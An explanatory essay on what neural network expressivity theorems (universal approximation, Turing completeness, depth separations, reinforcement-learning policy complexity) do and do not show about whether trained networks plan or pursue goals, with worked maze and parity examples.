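# What expressivity results do and do not show about learned goal-directed behaviour

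## Expressivity, learnability and goal-directed behaviour: the terms

Expressivity results are theorems about which functions a neural network can compute under some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. They draw heavily on the study of circuits and formal languages. In debates about AI safety, some people cite them as grounds for expecting trained networks to plan and pursue goals, while others cite them as grounds for thinking that such networks cannot. To judge whether a theorem of this kind supports either conclusion, we need to distinguish what a network could compute from what training makes it compute, and how a system behaves from how it arrives at that behaviour.

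### Networks and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer computes max(0, Wh + b), where the list h is the layer's input and the matrix W and the list b contain its weights. A network's depth is its number of layers, a layer's width is its number of units, and a forward pass is one run from input to output. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, add a step called attention, which lets the computation at each position in a text use information from other positions. A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates.

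Let θ denote all the network's weights and f(x; θ) its output on input x. A network with a fixed design defines a family of functions, one for each setting of θ. Expressivity concerns how wide a range of functions that family includes.

In practice, people rarely choose the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights θ and a loss L(θ), which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, on average, over a set of examples. Gradient descent takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually with a fresh batch of examples at each step. When there are no correct outputs to copy, reinforcement learning uses a reward instead and takes steps to increase the expected reward. A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs that differ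 only in their seed can end with different weights.

### Three claims about one function

Take some function g. Three claims about it are easy to run together:

- Some setting of the weights makes a network of the given design compute g. This is expressivity.
- A given training procedure finds such weights with feasible data and computation. This is learnability.
- This particular trained network computes g.

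*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines expressivity for yes-or-no questions as the existence of a function f in a given class such that f(x) is the right answer for every input x. The definition involves neither data nor a method for finding f. It is informative only when the class is restricted, because the class of all functions contains a correct f for every such question, even those that no computer program can settle.

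*Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), an entry in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online Notebooks, distinguishes eight grades, running from expressivity to learnability. The first is that a family of functions contains the target function exactly. The next is that the family can approximate the target as closely as desired, which is where universal approximation theorems belong. Later grades concern whether the target minimises the expected loss, and whether the best fit to finite data converges on it. An algorithm appears only in the last three grades, and gradient descent only in the last.

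Parity is the usual example of a function that networks can express and yet fail to learn. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suitable weights are easy to write down. For two bits x and y, the expression max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x + y − 1) is right in all four cases, and the pattern extends to n bits with one unit per bit. But Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, set out a classical argument that gradient descent cannot learn parities efficiently. Suppose the target is the parity of some unknown subset of the n bits. Gradient descent sees the examples only through approximate averages, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the averages carry almost no hint of which subset is the right one. No method that works from such averages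 can learn the whole class in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. (For training on small batches the result needs extra assumptions about batch size and numerical precision.)

The failure also appears in experiments. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on the parity of eight bits with 65,536 training examples. Even on those examples, accuracy stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent across five seeds, where guessing gives 50. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely has many input strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. With parity, every flip changes the output, and functions of that sort are provably unlearnable once the inputs are long enough.

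But learnability depends on the training procedure. Altabaa and colleagues also found that their transformers could not learn to report whether a given edge exists in a graph, which amounts to checking whether a list contains an item. The task became learnable when the training signal covered every edge as well as the final answer.

The same gap appears with procedures closer to planning. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) wrote Bellman-Ford, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, directly into the weights of a graph network, which passes information along a graph's edges. This took about 500 weights. Similar networks that learned from examples averaged 87 per cent accuracy on graphs larger than those in training. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that certain networks exist but acknowledges that gradient descent may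 not consistently reach them.

Learnability also does not settle what any one network has learned. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds with the same data and settings. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40. At many network sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalised to the longer numbers and one that mostly did not. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in Pythia, a suite of public language models, with ten training runs at each size. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes some runs learned it and others never did, but at 160 million and 410 million weights all ten succeeded, so the difference between runs can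 disappear, at least for a simple task. Where runs still differ, "networks like this can learn g" is a claim about probability, and finding out whether a particular network has learned g requires examining that network.

The reverse inferences do hold. If no setting of the weights computes g, no amount of training will find one, and a single trained network that computes g proves that suitable weights exist. An impossibility theorem therefore also limits what training can produce, provided that its assumptions fit the network in question, whereas an existence theorem does not show that training will find the weights. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do across nineteen task settings, and predictions of failure held up much better than predictions of success. Some of the correct predictions were right for the wrong reason. For example, according to several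 of the theories, transformers cannot express parity, but the failure to fit even the training data suggests that the obstacle lay in the training.

### Policy, planning and goal pursuit

A policy is a rule that maps each situation, and sometimes a stated goal, to an action. Arghal, Chen and colleagues write it as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). A network that takes in a description of a situation and outputs an action is a policy, so theorems about functions bear on behaviour. The definition doesn't specify how the system computes the mapping.

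Planning is one way of computing a policy. A system that plans chooses an action by predicting its outcome and comparing that outcome with a goal. Two systems can thus have the same policy although only one of them plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Under this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer and not by the cap.

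Goal pursuit is a stable tendency to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances, including when obstacles appear. The criteria for it come largely from writing about living things. *Mind Everywhere* lists persistence, which is continuing to work toward a goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, which includes reaching the goal from different starting points. *What does it mean to be an agent?* emphasizes compensation, in which a goal-directed system changes its own processes to correct for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from its end state. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts such systems with a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it.

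Planning and goal pursuit can each occur without the other. A car's route finder plans, but it heads for whatever address the driver types in and has no lasting tendency toward any of them. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees despite cold nights and open windows, but it uses a fixed response to a temperature reading and doesn't predict the consequences of its actions. We also can't infer which goal a system has from the fact that it plans. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would behave the same way in those mazes in either case.

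*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Arghal and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too think behaviour alone is not enough, since an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Success can also be hard to interpret. In one of their tests, a language model had to cross a grid that contained a useless key. It reached the target in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the key in 17 per cent.

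### A maze, a table and a search

A two-by-two maze shows why an agent's behaviour may not determine which procedure produced it. Square A is at the bottom left, B at the bottom right, C at the top left and D at the top right. The agent starts at A and has to reach D. It can go up to C and then right, or right to B and then up. Walls may block any of the four passages between neighbouring squares.

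One policy is a table that stores the moves for three layouts and returns "up, right" for any other layout. The other policy is a search. It finds the squares the agent can reach from A in one move, then the squares it can reach from those, and so on until it finds D, and it returns the moves that lead there. If both routes are open, it returns the one through C.

| Passage closed by a wall | Moves from the table | Moves from the search |
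|---|---|---|
| A–B (listed) | up, right | up, right |
| A–C (listed) | right, up | right, up |
| B–D (listed) | up, right | up, right |
| C–D (not listed) | up, right (stuck at C) | right, up (reaches D) |

Only the search counts as planning in the sense defined above, because it works out where moves lead and checks the result against D. The procedures make the same moves on the three listed layouts, so an observer who saw only those layouts could not tell which one was running. Their moves differ on the layout outside the list.

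Testing a system on a new maze gives only limited evidence of how it chooses its moves. The rule "go up if the way is open, otherwise go right" uses neither a list nor a search, yet like the table it succeeds on the three listed layouts and gets stuck on the other. A longer table would pass the test. Seven of the sixteen possible layouts have an open route from A to D, and a table with seven entries matches the search on all seven. A correct move in a new maze is evidence of search only if there is reason to think that the maze was not in the table and that no simpler rule covers it.

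Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on real networks in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. One of the networks, DT-Net, had learned from 9×9 mazes without loops. It solved all the test mazes of that kind and, with enough repetitions of its main block of layers, all the larger ones up to 99×99. On mazes with loops, its accuracy fell sharply and the loops stayed in its answers. Dead-end filling fails in the same way, because it blocks off dead ends one after another until only the path remains, and a loop has no dead end to block. Across 143,000 mazes, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time, wrong answers included. But when the starting square had more than one neighbour, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped to 72 per cent, although dead-end filling can solve such mazes. The tests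 outside the training set therefore make it likely that DT-Net does something close to dead-end filling, but show that it does not follow that procedure exactly.

### Worst cases and growing inputs

Theorems about networks also differ in which functions and which inputs they cover. A worst-case claim is about the hardest member of a class, so one bad function is enough to make it true, while a typical-case claim is about the members that usually come up. Gradient descent fails to learn parity, but networks learn many practical tasks well, and Furman and colleagues infer that practical tasks must have some helpful property that worst-case targets lack. It is still unclear what that property is.

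An asymptotic claim concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, typically whether one network of fixed size can handle every input length. A claim about a single input size can be true for trivial reasons. As Altabaa and colleagues point out, a large enough network may solve a task at one input size by memorising a lookup table. The table needs 256 entries for parity on eight bits and at most sixteen for the four-square maze. Tables soon become impractical, because a 5×5 maze has 40 passages between neighbouring squares and so 2⁴⁰ possible layouts, about 1.1 trillion. But a proof that no fixed network solves mazes of every size leaves open whether some network solves all the 5×5 ones, which may be all that a user needs.

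## The view that networks can plan because they can represent any function

The simplest argument from expressivity to planning starts from the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. A planner's policy is a function from situations to actions, so some network acts at least roughly as the planner does. Some people also expect a network trained on tasks that reward planning to end up planning. That expectation needs further premises, because the theorem shows only that a network approximating the planner's policy exists.

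### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Such a network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

where x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 and each term is one unit. The function σ is continuous and tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Take any continuous function f of such inputs and any error ε > 0. Cybenko proved that for some number of units N and some weights, |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x. The theorem puts no limit on N or on the size of the weights. The proof doesn't construct the network either. It supposes that sums of this form miss some continuous function and derives a contradiction.

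Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published a similar theorem in the same year. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, derives it from networks whose units compute exponentials. The product of two exponentials is another exponential, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximation, applies to sums of exponentials. Sums of sigmoid units can then approximate each exponential. *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, by Hutter, explains that any continuous σ works unless it is a polynomial, so the theorem also covers the max(0, z) units of modern networks.

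A policy that picks one of a few actions is not continuous, because it jumps where the best action changes. Cybenko also showed that if a rule divides the inputs into finitely many regions, a network can make the total volume of misclassified points as small as desired. Some errors remain because the network computes a continuous function, which cannot jump.

### How many units it takes

Sutherland gives a simple, direct construction in one dimension. Let g be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds M in size. The construction divides the interval into N = M/ε pieces, rounding up, so that no piece is wider than ε/M. A threshold unit at the left end bᵢ of each piece outputs 0 until x reaches bᵢ and 1 from then on. The first unit has weight g(0), and each later unit has weight g(bᵢ) − g(bᵢ₋₁). As x increases, the units switch on one after another, and their weights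 add up to the value of g at the left end of the piece containing x. Since x is at most ε/M from that point, the sum differs from g(x) by at most M × ε/M = ε.

For g(x) = x and ε = 0.1, this takes ten units. At x = 0.37 the network returns 0.3, an error of 0.07. At x = 5 it returns 0.9, because every unit is on. The theorem's guarantee covers only the chosen region, and here the approximation fails as soon as x leaves that region.

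With d inputs, the pieces become the cells of a grid. If g changes by at most M times the largest change in any one input, cells with sides of ε/M are small enough, and there are about (M/ε)^d of them. The first layer finds where x lies along each axis, and the second has one unit per cell, which switches on only when x is in that cell. The output weights store the value of g in each cell. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten inputs give 10¹⁰ cells and a hundred inputs give 10¹⁰⁰. Sutherland adds that the version with max(0, z) units needs very large weights and keeps the error small only on average over the region.

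The grid network is a larger version of the stored table from the maze example. If g is a planner's policy, the network copies the planner's choices without planning.

A counting argument shows that no cleverer design avoids this growth for arbitrary continuous functions. The ten-dimensional cube can be divided into 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells with sides of 0.25. With a slope of at most 1, g can have either a bump or a dent of size 0.125 in each cell. Any two different patterns of bumps and dents differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no network can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 patterns, so for most of them, writing down the network takes about a million bits. Each further input multiplies that number of bits by four. Useful functions have far more structure than a random pattern of bumps, and deep networks can exploit some of it, but the universal approximation theorem doesn't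 use that structure.

### Turing completeness

Universal approximation concerns a fixed number of inputs, but a planner may face problems of any size. Theorists therefore also ask whether a design is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer program can. The usual test is whether it can imitate every Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape that it reads and writes one symbol at a time.

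*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that transformers are Turing complete, using techniques that many later papers reuse. The transformer in the proof simulates a Turing machine by producing one output for each of the machine's steps, which records the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. Three layers compute the next output. The first applies the machine's rules to get the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. The second computes the new position on the tape from the record of past moves. The third finds the last time the machine was at that position and copies the symbol it wrote there. These three layers, plus one that encodes the input, are enough for any Turing machine, and only their width depends on the machine.

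The proof assumes that the network calculates with exact fractions of any length, that attention can fall entirely on the best match, and that the network can run for any number of steps. The precision is essential to this construction because a fixed number of digits provides only finitely many codes for positions on the tape. Pérez and colleagues show that their transformer is then no longer Turing-complete.

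Later proofs need less precision. The 2026 paper *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* uses attention weights whose precision grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps or of the memory used. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both the precision and the number of weights constant. They use the context window, the stretch of text that the transformer can attend to, as a queue, in which the oldest token drops out as a new one joins. To simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of tape, their transformer needs a window proportional to s and generates a number of tokens proportional to t × s. A search with a million steps and a thousand cells would take on the order of a billion tokens.

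Li and Wang apply their result to planning. A transformer of this kind could run Levin's universal search, which tries all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. Up to a constant factor, this method solves any planning problem as fast as the best program for it. But the constant is roughly 2^ℓ when the best program is ℓ bits long. For a program of only 100 bits, the search is slower by a factor of about 10³⁰.

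There is also a dispute about what these proofs describe. Li and Wang's window has to grow with the problem, and they adjust the codes for positions as it grows. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that results of this sort concern a family of transformers, one for each input size, while a company deploys a single model with a fixed window. What the single model can compute depends heavily on what happens when the window fills up:

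- If the model replaces old text with a summary, the whole system has only a constant amount of memory. It cannot recognise palindromes of every length, for example.
- If the window slides along a string and the model adds its output to the end, the system matches a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the input.
- If the model can read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing-complete. A tool that runs Python programs makes it so whatever the transformer itself computes.

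Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proving that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length. Even with unlimited precision, changing one token among n (other than the last) moves the output of a transformer with L layers by at most C(ln n)^(L−1)/n, where C is a constant for that network. With three layers, this limit is about 250 times smaller at a million tokens than at a thousand. So when a single digit decides the answer, the network cannot keep a fixed margin between right and wrong answers as inputs grow without bound. Agents built from transformers, a memory and simple tools do not have this limitation.

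The dispute matters less for planning than it may seem. A laptop also fails the strict test because its memory is finite, but it can still find routes through cities.

### What the theorems refute

Expressivity results refute the claim, sometimes made, that a neural network could not plan even in principle because it is only arithmetic or statistics. Universal approximation alone is not quite enough to refute it, because a sceptic can accept that some network matches a planner's moves and reply that the network might be a table of stored answers. A network that goes through the planner's steps refutes this objection.

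A network that plans is easy to build for mazes. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when a and b are both true, and 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one of them is. A square lies within k + 1 moves of the goal if it lies within k moves, or if an open passage joins it to a square that lies within k moves. A couple of layers can compute this for every square at once. No shortest route in a 5×5 maze is longer than 24 moves, so repeating these layers 24 times is enough, and a final stage picks a move to a square nearer the goal. The whole network needs a few thousand units. It works for any layout and any goal square, and its intermediate values record which squares lead to the goal within a given number of moves, so it plans by the definition used here.

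The same can be done for planners in general. Sutherland notes that if a program computes a yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits in at most T steps, a network of size proportional to T² computes it too. The construction by Pérez and colleagues also follows the machine step by step. Saldyt and Kambhampati provide a working example with their hand-written weights for Bellman-Ford. Anyone who holds that arithmetic cannot amount to planning would also have to deny that a car's route finder plans, because its processor does only arithmetic and logic.

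This result matters because it removes an objection that would otherwise rule out planning by networks from the start. It applies to networks that somebody has designed to plan.

### Ten layers for a tenth of a second

The grid construction can require an impractically large network, so a defender of the view needs some reason to think that a network of feasible size would be enough. The deep-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever gave one, based on the brain, in his January 2015 essay *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so if a person solves a problem in a tenth of a second, the neurons involved have had time for only about ten firings in a row. Sutskever concluded that a large network with ten layers should be able to do anything that a person can do in a tenth of a second, and that it need not be exponentially large, because the brain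 isn't.

Apart from some trivial arithmetic, the argument is empirical. The firing rate and the speed of human perception are measurements. The weakest premise is that an artificial unit does at least as much in one layer as a neuron does in one firing. Sutskever concedes that this is "not scientific fact", since real neurons may be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less. The post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* calls his theorizing of this kind simplistic and gives the assumed equivalence of real and artificial neurons as an example. If one neuron did the work of several layers of units, the network would need more than ten layers, which would weaken the argument but not refute it.

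A second limit is that the argument covers only quick responses. Sutskever's examples are recognising a face or an emotion and understanding speech. He extends the argument to any expert who performs a highly complex task in a fraction of a second, which might include a chess master who sees a good move at a glance. But the master may be relying on years of practice without working through any moves and replies, in which case ten layers would be enough to reproduce the habit. By the same count, a minute of deliberate thought allows about 6,000 firings in a row.

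Sutskever's conclusion is also conditional. The large network could solve the task if its connections had the right values, but he treats whether training finds those values as a separate question. He had reason to, because in his own experiments he trained networks to compute the parity of 25 and of 29 bits but never managed 31.

### From "can" to "does"

Sutskever was less careful about the distinction in an interview with Beyer (2015) later that year, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. He said the primary question is whether the model can represent a good solution, and if it can, "it's only a matter of getting the data and training it". This approach worked for image recognition, where he and Alex Krizhevsky trained larger networks than anyone before them and got much better results. But that success is evidence about training on images, and nobody could have predicted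 it from an approximation theorem.

*Beyond the Black Box*, a recent survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), also conflates what networks can represent with what training produces. It describes the 1989 theorem as a mathematical assurance that networks could represent any continuous function, and ChatGPT as "the definitive proof of that potential". The theorem had already been proved, and it would be just as true if ChatGPT had failed. ChatGPT demonstrated that training a particular design on a great deal of text produces useful weights.

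Universality does not show that a trained network will plan, because a family of networks that can approximate every continuous function contains planners, stored tables, and policies that steer an agent into walls. If the ability to represent a planner were a good reason to expect planning, the ability to represent a policy that never plans would be an equally good reason to expect the opposite. Universality is also not unique to networks. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out that polynomials have the same property, which Weierstrass proved in 1885, and that large enough lookup tables can also approximate anything. Sutherland observes that some network closely approximates a very smart person's response to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and that some enormous decision tree does too, yet few people conclude that decision trees fitted to data will think like very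 smart people.

The point can be put in terms of probability. Let U be the fact that networks of some design can approximate any continuous function. By Bayes' rule, U changes the odds that a particular trained network plans by the factor

P(U | it plans) / P(U | it does not plan).

For someone who already accepts that networks can represent planners, both probabilities are 1, so the odds do not change. Someone who thought a network could not plan should revise that opinion after learning about the constructions above, but further proofs of universality add no further evidence.

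The argument that training should find a planner if a planner does best assumes that training finds the best weights. Hutter notes that when a learning algorithm reaches the global minimum of the loss, what it can learn coincides with what the network can represent. But finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to manage it in every case, and Sutherland answers "Maybe not" to the question of whether gradient descent comes close. Even a perfect search would optimise performance only on a finite set of examples. Hutter gives a theorem that a network with one hidden layer of T units can fit any T examples exactly, provided that no input appears with two different answers, and fitting them puts no constraint on the network's outputs elsewhere. For instance, a training loss computed from the three listed layouts of the two-by-two maze cannot be lower for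 the search than for the table.

The inference could be repaired by adding the premises that stored answers and simple rules do worse than planning on the training task, that gradient descent gets close to the best weights, and that the training data determine how the network behaves in new situations. Each may be true of some tasks and some networks. But these are claims about tasks, training and data, and someone who could establish them would hardly need the universal approximation theorem. Arguments that count the goals a network could have need a similar premise about which goals training selects.

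The same theorem came up in an online debate about the dangers of advanced AI. An essayist had written that a large enough network can approximate any algorithm, but that we neither control which algorithm training produces nor know how to read it off the weights. A commenter objected that the theorem holds only for bounded inputs, and that transformers are not Turing-complete because they run out of codes for positions on an unlimited tape. The essayist replied that this was irrelevant, because humans cannot use an unlimited tape either and are still generally intelligent, and because fairly small networks already do well at the tasks that matter.

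The author was right about the tape. But the theorem adds almost nothing to the reply, whose evidence is the performance of small trained networks, which the theorem does not predict. The essay's original sentence used the theorem for a weaker claim. If a network can implement many algorithms, then knowing its design does not tell us which one it runs after training.

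## The view that limited network size favours planning over stored responses

The universal approximation theorem puts no limit on the size of a network, so it gives no reason to expect a planner rather than an enormous table. Real networks have a fixed number of weights, and some researchers think this limit makes training more likely to produce planners. A table of good responses grows with the number of situations it covers, whereas a search procedure stays the same size, so a network without room for the table may have to search. Theorems about how much smaller a deep network can be than a shallow one that computes the same function seem to support this argument, as do theorems about decision problems whose rules are simple but whose best policies are complicated.

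### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a maze. Suppose training favours procedures with short descriptions, and the task is to get through one long maze. A network could store every turn, or it could contain a general method for finding routes, whose description is the same length however long the maze is. For a long enough maze, the general method has the shorter description. Training might then produce a network that can solve any maze, although it was trained on only one.

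A route through n two-way junctions takes n bits to write down. A program for the kind of search used in the two-by-two maze might take 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. By this rough estimate, the list of turns for a single maze is shorter than the program until the route has about 1,600 junctions. Search saves much more space when there are many mazes. For 5×5 mazes, the search network described earlier is far smaller than a table of all the solvable layouts, though for two-by-two mazes the table is probably smaller.

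Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in tasks that vary widely in detail but keep the same overall structure. Chess, for example, has a vast number of positions, but a tree search guided by learned judgements plays well in all of them. They don't expect it in tic-tac-toe, where a few rules give perfect play, or in a classifier trained on random noise, which has no structure to compress.

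They also offer a toy model of how varied a task has to be. It measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend and faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend bits on tuning the responses directly, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then receives a total of

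(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, because tuning has to be shared among the N situations and search does not. If each further bit of search costs more than the last, the best x is where f′(x) = N. Take P = 1,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = 10x². With one kind of situation, the best x is 0.05, so nearly everything should go into tuning. With a hundred kinds the best x is 5, and each situation receives 12.5 bits, compared with 10 from tuning alone.

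Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications. An important one is that every situation needs a completely different policy, so no simple rule can serve many situations and the only alternative to search is to store the answers. Many real tasks do have such rules. For example, dead-end filling, which DT-Net seems to have come close to learning, is compact and doesn't compare routes.

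### Folding a line

A depth separation is a proof that some function needs few units in a deep network but very many in a shallow one. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, constructs an example from a single triangle. Let T rise in a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1/2, and fall back to 0 at z = 1. Three units in two layers compute it:

T(z) = max(0, 2·max(0, z) − 4·max(0, z − 1/2)).

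Applying T is like folding a strip of paper in half and stretching it back to its original length, because z and 1 − z end up at the same point. Feeding the output of T into a second copy of T gives a function with two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2^k. With three copies, an input of 0.3 goes to 0.6, then to 0.8, then to 0.4.

Each fold adds two layers and doubles the number of pieces, so ten folds produce 1,024 pieces with 20 layers and 30 units. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so matching this function exactly takes 1,023 units.

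The gap remains even if an approximation is enough. For every k, Telgarsky gives a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but that any network of the same kind of units with at most k layers and 2^k units misses by at least 1/64 on average. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, and no 20-layer network with up to a million units has an average error below 1/64. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the result to older theorems showing that reducing a logic circuit's depth can also make its size grow exponentially.

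A single extra layer can be enough to avoid exponential growth in a network's width. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) consider a function of d inputs that depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the square of each input in the first layer, add the squares, and apply a function of one variable to the sum in the second. The width it needs grows only as a power of d. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit responds to position along a single direction. Eldan and Shamir prove that such a network cannot get its error below a fixed level unless its width grows exponentially with d.

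None of these functions involves planning, so the theorems support the argument from compactness only indirectly. They show that a procedure that builds on its own intermediate results can be far smaller than a flat list of cases. Search and repeated folding are both procedures of this kind.

How much depth reduces the size of a network also depends on how size is measured. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) measure it by the weights instead of the number of units. Roughly, they multiply the sizes of the weights along each path from input to output, then add up the products. On this measure, any network that computes the function with ten folds has a size of at least 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million, whatever its depth. This is because the folds depend on the weights of 2 and 4, which stretch the strip back to full length each time. If T were only half as high, repeating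 it would still give a single triangle. For functions of one variable, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that a network with one hidden layer can match any deep network with at most twice the size on this measure. A training method that keeps weights small may therefore do little to favour the folded solution, even though that solution uses very few units.

### Simple dynamics and a complicated policy

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply these ideas to decisions. In their main example the situation is a number s between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions:

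- action 0 moves s to 2s mod 1;
- action 1 moves s to 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1.

Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and a small penalty for taking action 1. A reward h steps away is multiplied by γ^h, where γ = 1 − 1/H, so H is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. With H = 10, γ is 0.9, action 1 adds 1/1,024, and the penalty is about 0.077. For each action, the graph of the next state against s has at most three straight pieces.

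The optimal policy is easiest to see when s is written in binary. Doubling s shifts its digits one place to the left and drops the first, and the reward depends on the first digit, so the digits of s give the future rewards in order. When H = 10, action 1 also adds 1 to the tenth digit of the new number, which was the eleventh digit of s. If that digit is 0, it becomes 1 and brings a reward ten steps later, worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 now, for a penalty of 0.077. If the digit is already 1, it becomes 0 and a 1 carries to the left, and the penalty is large enough that the action isn't worth taking. So the optimal policy takes action 1 exactly when the eleventh digit of s is 0.

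That digit changes each time s increases by 1/2,048, so the policy has 2^(H+1) = 2,048 pieces. The best action is 1 at s = 0.3 and 0 at s = 0.3005.

Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92 per cent of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows at least as fast as e^(cH)/H. It follows that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot reach 92 per cent for every H if its width grows only as a power of H. They show only that the constant c is positive, so the theorem gives no minimum number of pieces for H = 10. But the simplest policy, always taking action 0, earns 5.00 on average from a random starting point, which is 79 per cent of the optimal policy's average of about 6.36.

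An agent that looks ahead can store much less information. Suppose it knows the dynamics and has a rough Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. For each possible first action, the agent tries every sequence of k further actions, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the Q-function to estimate what comes after. Dong and colleagues prove that a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is then enough for optimal play, which reduces the number of pieces by a factor of 2^k. With H = 10, five steps of lookahead reduce the 2,048 pieces to 64, and ten steps reduce them to two. But trying every sequence takes more computation, because the agent has to compare 32 continuations of each first action with five steps of lookahead and 1,024 with ten.

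### Reading one digit

However, the optimal policy depends on only one binary digit of s, and a deep network can compute it without comparing alternatives. The network doubles s, subtracts 1 if the result is at least 1, and repeats this ten times. It then takes action 1 if the final number is below 1/2. About thirty max(0, z) units are enough if steep ramps replace the exact jumps, though the network then makes errors on a tiny fraction of inputs.

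By the definition used here, this network is a borderline case of planning, because its ten doublings also simulate taking action 0 ten times. But it follows only one possible future and never computes what action 1 would lead to, whereas the lookahead agent compares 1,024 continuations of each action. The lower bound is therefore evidence against shallow networks, but not against deep networks that do no search.

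The planner in these results is also a separate program that uses a learned model of the dynamics. Dong and colleagues compare a network alone with a network plus this program, so they don't show that a network of limited size would develop its own search. They did try a network with about H layers that imitates the repeated steps of lookahead. It can represent the Q-function, but they found it hard to train even on a toy problem.

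To find out how common such problems are, they generated 1,000 at random, with dynamics of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6 per cent of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. A second method, designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, produced policies with more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 per cent of cases. Simple dynamics can therefore produce complicated policies without careful construction, but how often they do depends heavily on the kind of problem.

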